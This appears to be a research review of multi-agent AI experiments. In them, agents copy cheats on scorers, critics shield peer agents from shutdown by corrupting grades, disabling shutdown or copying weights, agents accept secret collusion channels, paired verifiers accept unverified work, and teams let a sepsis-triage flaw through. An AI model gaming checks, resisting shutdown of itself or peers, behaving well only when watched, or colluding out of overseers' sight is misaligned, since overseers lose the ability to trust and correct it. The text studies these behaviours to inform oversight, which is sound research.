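Telling agents what the check accepts was enough to make many of them cheat, even when they had nobody to cooperate with. Agents also copied a cheat nearly as often when it seemed to be their own as when it seemed to be another agent's. A message endorsing the cheat made no difference, although colluders should respond to such an invitation. These results fit imitation and a belief that the check permits cheating much better than they fit collusion.

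None of the experiments tests collusion directly, because no agent's reward depended on what a teammate did. A researcher could add this dependence by giving two agents a shared reward that both lose if either reports the faulty test. If agents stayed silent more often than they did with separate rewards, the shared reward would be the likely cause.

The warnings are the closest these experiments come to agents challenging each other. With one cheat among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 after a second. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated despite warnings. An overseer who relies on agents to expose each other therefore needs them to speak up before the scorer approves the work. Vaid planted these warnings, so they don't show how often agents would warn each other unprompted.

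Which models copy cheats seems to depend on the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to exploit a scorer, then showed their code to 14 models without that training. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a hack of its own 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% of the time, and GPT-5.5 almost never. In Vaid's experiments, the only Claude model was the most honest. The two studies covered different models and kinds of cheating, so neither supports a general ranking of companies.

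The targets had no points at stake either, but Hu and colleagues show how cheating could start to benefit the agents that did it. When another agent assigned the tasks, it could come to favour agents that hacked, because their work passed. Fewer hacks got through when the coder or a separate agent reviewed the code, although the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Protecting a peer from shutdown

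Agents might also cover for each other out of something like sympathy. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier news report on the research, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), describes seven models, without Claude Opus 4.5.

In the experiments, one model works as a critic at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it either grades another agent's work or manages the server that holds that agent's weights. If the critic does its job faithfully, the other agent is shut down. In one scenario, the critic grades a financial report that shows steady losses. The company's guidelines require a C, and a C triggers the shutdown. In another, the critic has to move only recent files off a server that is about to close, and the other agent's weights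 are in an older file.

Nobody asks the critic to protect its peer. It learns from a file or a stored memory how well the two have worked together, which is summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misconduct: introducing errors into the evaluation, disabling the shutdown, behaving well only when monitored, and copying the peer's weights to another server.

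Every model protected its peers to some extent, even those with a bad record, and did so more for peers it had worked with well. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal also hinders the overseer, but the overseer knows about it.

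*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, casts doubt on the idea that these results show loyalty among AIs. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. They may have been generally reluctant to cause harm. Kahn reports that the original researchers suggested this explanation, along with role-playing and patterns in the training data. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know the cause.

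The replication found the same trend in most scenarios for the five models it tested, though the exact rates are less certain. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, perhaps because the model had changed. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective. Confusion is unlikely to explain Kimi K2.5's misbehavior, because in 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, a classifier found that its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead.

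The critic earned no points for either protecting its peer or grading honestly. The experiment therefore shows that other motives can affect a checker with nothing at stake, but not how strong they are, because even the slightest concern for the peer is enough to make such a checker cheat. Researchers could measure the strength of these motives by raising the reward for honest grading until the critic stopped protecting its peer. If it stopped at 1 point, an overseer could easily overcome the sympathy with rewards. If it continued at 1,000, rewarding agents for informing on each other would be unlikely to work.

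### Secret channels in games and teams

Agents in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* could win points. To use a secret channel in the card game Liar's Bar, they had to accept the offer of it, choose a partner and get the partner's consent. The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted it every time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

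The small open-weight models that went on to play scored higher after the channel opened. Players in this game can lie about their cards, and the next player may challenge the claim. The partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game. They bluffed only a little more often than before, so most of the gain probably came from challenging each other less.

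Points were only part of the motive. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the channel fell to 68%, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted it every time. The offer also appeared to come from the game's designer, which may have made the channel seem legitimate. When the offer didn't mention the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 100% to zero, but most of the models that had accepted the channel still did.

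Refusals also depended on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused when the researchers only stopped calling the advantage unfair, but it accepted the same channel every time when they also removed the adversarial language. Two agents planning to deceive an overseer could describe their plan in neutral terms, so a refusal in the first test offers little reassurance.

One model's refusal could still block many alliances. When offered a second tool, a secret hint about strategy, GPT-4.1 always accepted it but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of these alliances formed. Claude resembles the helpful agent in Christiano's market, except that GPT-4.1 could have chosen another partner.

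The partners in Liar's Bar gained an advantage over rival players, and no overseer lost anything. *Colosseum* is closer to the problem an overseer faces, because its agents share a task and a coalition can reduce the whole team's result. The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel without asking them to collude. Most models showed some tendency to favour the pair over the team. However, in the researchers' example message, one agent just claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which an overseer might welcome.

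When the researchers gave agents a secret goal, some wrote messages planning to collude but then often chose actions that didn't serve the plan. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would overestimate the collusion. The pricing agents similarly wrote about price wars but never started one. The agents without a secret goal had no separate points to gain, so their behaviour isn't evidence about what point-maximising agents would do.

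### Partners paid for correct verdicts

*Sticky Collusion* combines points, mutual checking and violations of the overseer's rules. The paired agents can't send each other the complete logs that the rules require, and the experimenter counts it as collusion when both accept the work anyway. Many pairs that were rewarded for correct verdicts soon colluded, while pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of ten rounds.

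This collusion is unusual because the agents don't depend on each other's silence, unlike the two agents that hide each other's flaws. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is correct, whatever its partner decides. If the partner's work is good with probability *p*, accepting it earns an average of 10*p* points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). Accepting therefore earns more whenever the work is more likely good than bad, even if the partner rejects everything.

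Replacing one partner confirms that much of the behaviour belongs to each agent separately. After the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomers never accepted unverified work, even though they talked to an agent that broke the rule.

But while collusion was still rewarded, newcomers learned to accept it. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs when one agent was an old partner, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent this. Shuffling partners therefore looks like a weak remedy when the scoring still rewards the misconduct.

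When the reward stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Partial erasure was less reliable: GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding once it lost the record of past conversations, but DeepSeek continued whichever part the experimenter removed. In a run where the agents kept their memories, one Gemini agent learned that the reward had ended and reasoned, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn," but then accepted the work.

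### When nobody checks

A team of agents can let a flaw through without imitation, sympathy or collusion. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders that couldn't talk to each other. All the agents shared one goal, and none had points of its own to gain or lose.

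One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the same model working alone. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models tested, at 3 points. An overseer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model behaves alone.

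Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves it to the others to act. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, and less often tried to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

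Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. A group chat helped the more capable models somewhat on the sepsis task. The most reliable change was to give the team a written safety specification and make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to edit any part of it. This brought the teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case. The researchers tested only Claude models.

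If a team stays silent about a flaw, an overseer shouldn't assume that its members are colluding, because perhaps none of them looked for it. Making a single safety lead responsible for finding flaws could also backfire with agents that want only points, because a guilty agent would have to bribe only the lead. The same problem arises in Christiano's market when only one other agent understands a proposal. Rewarding the other coders for valid reports as well would reduce this risk.
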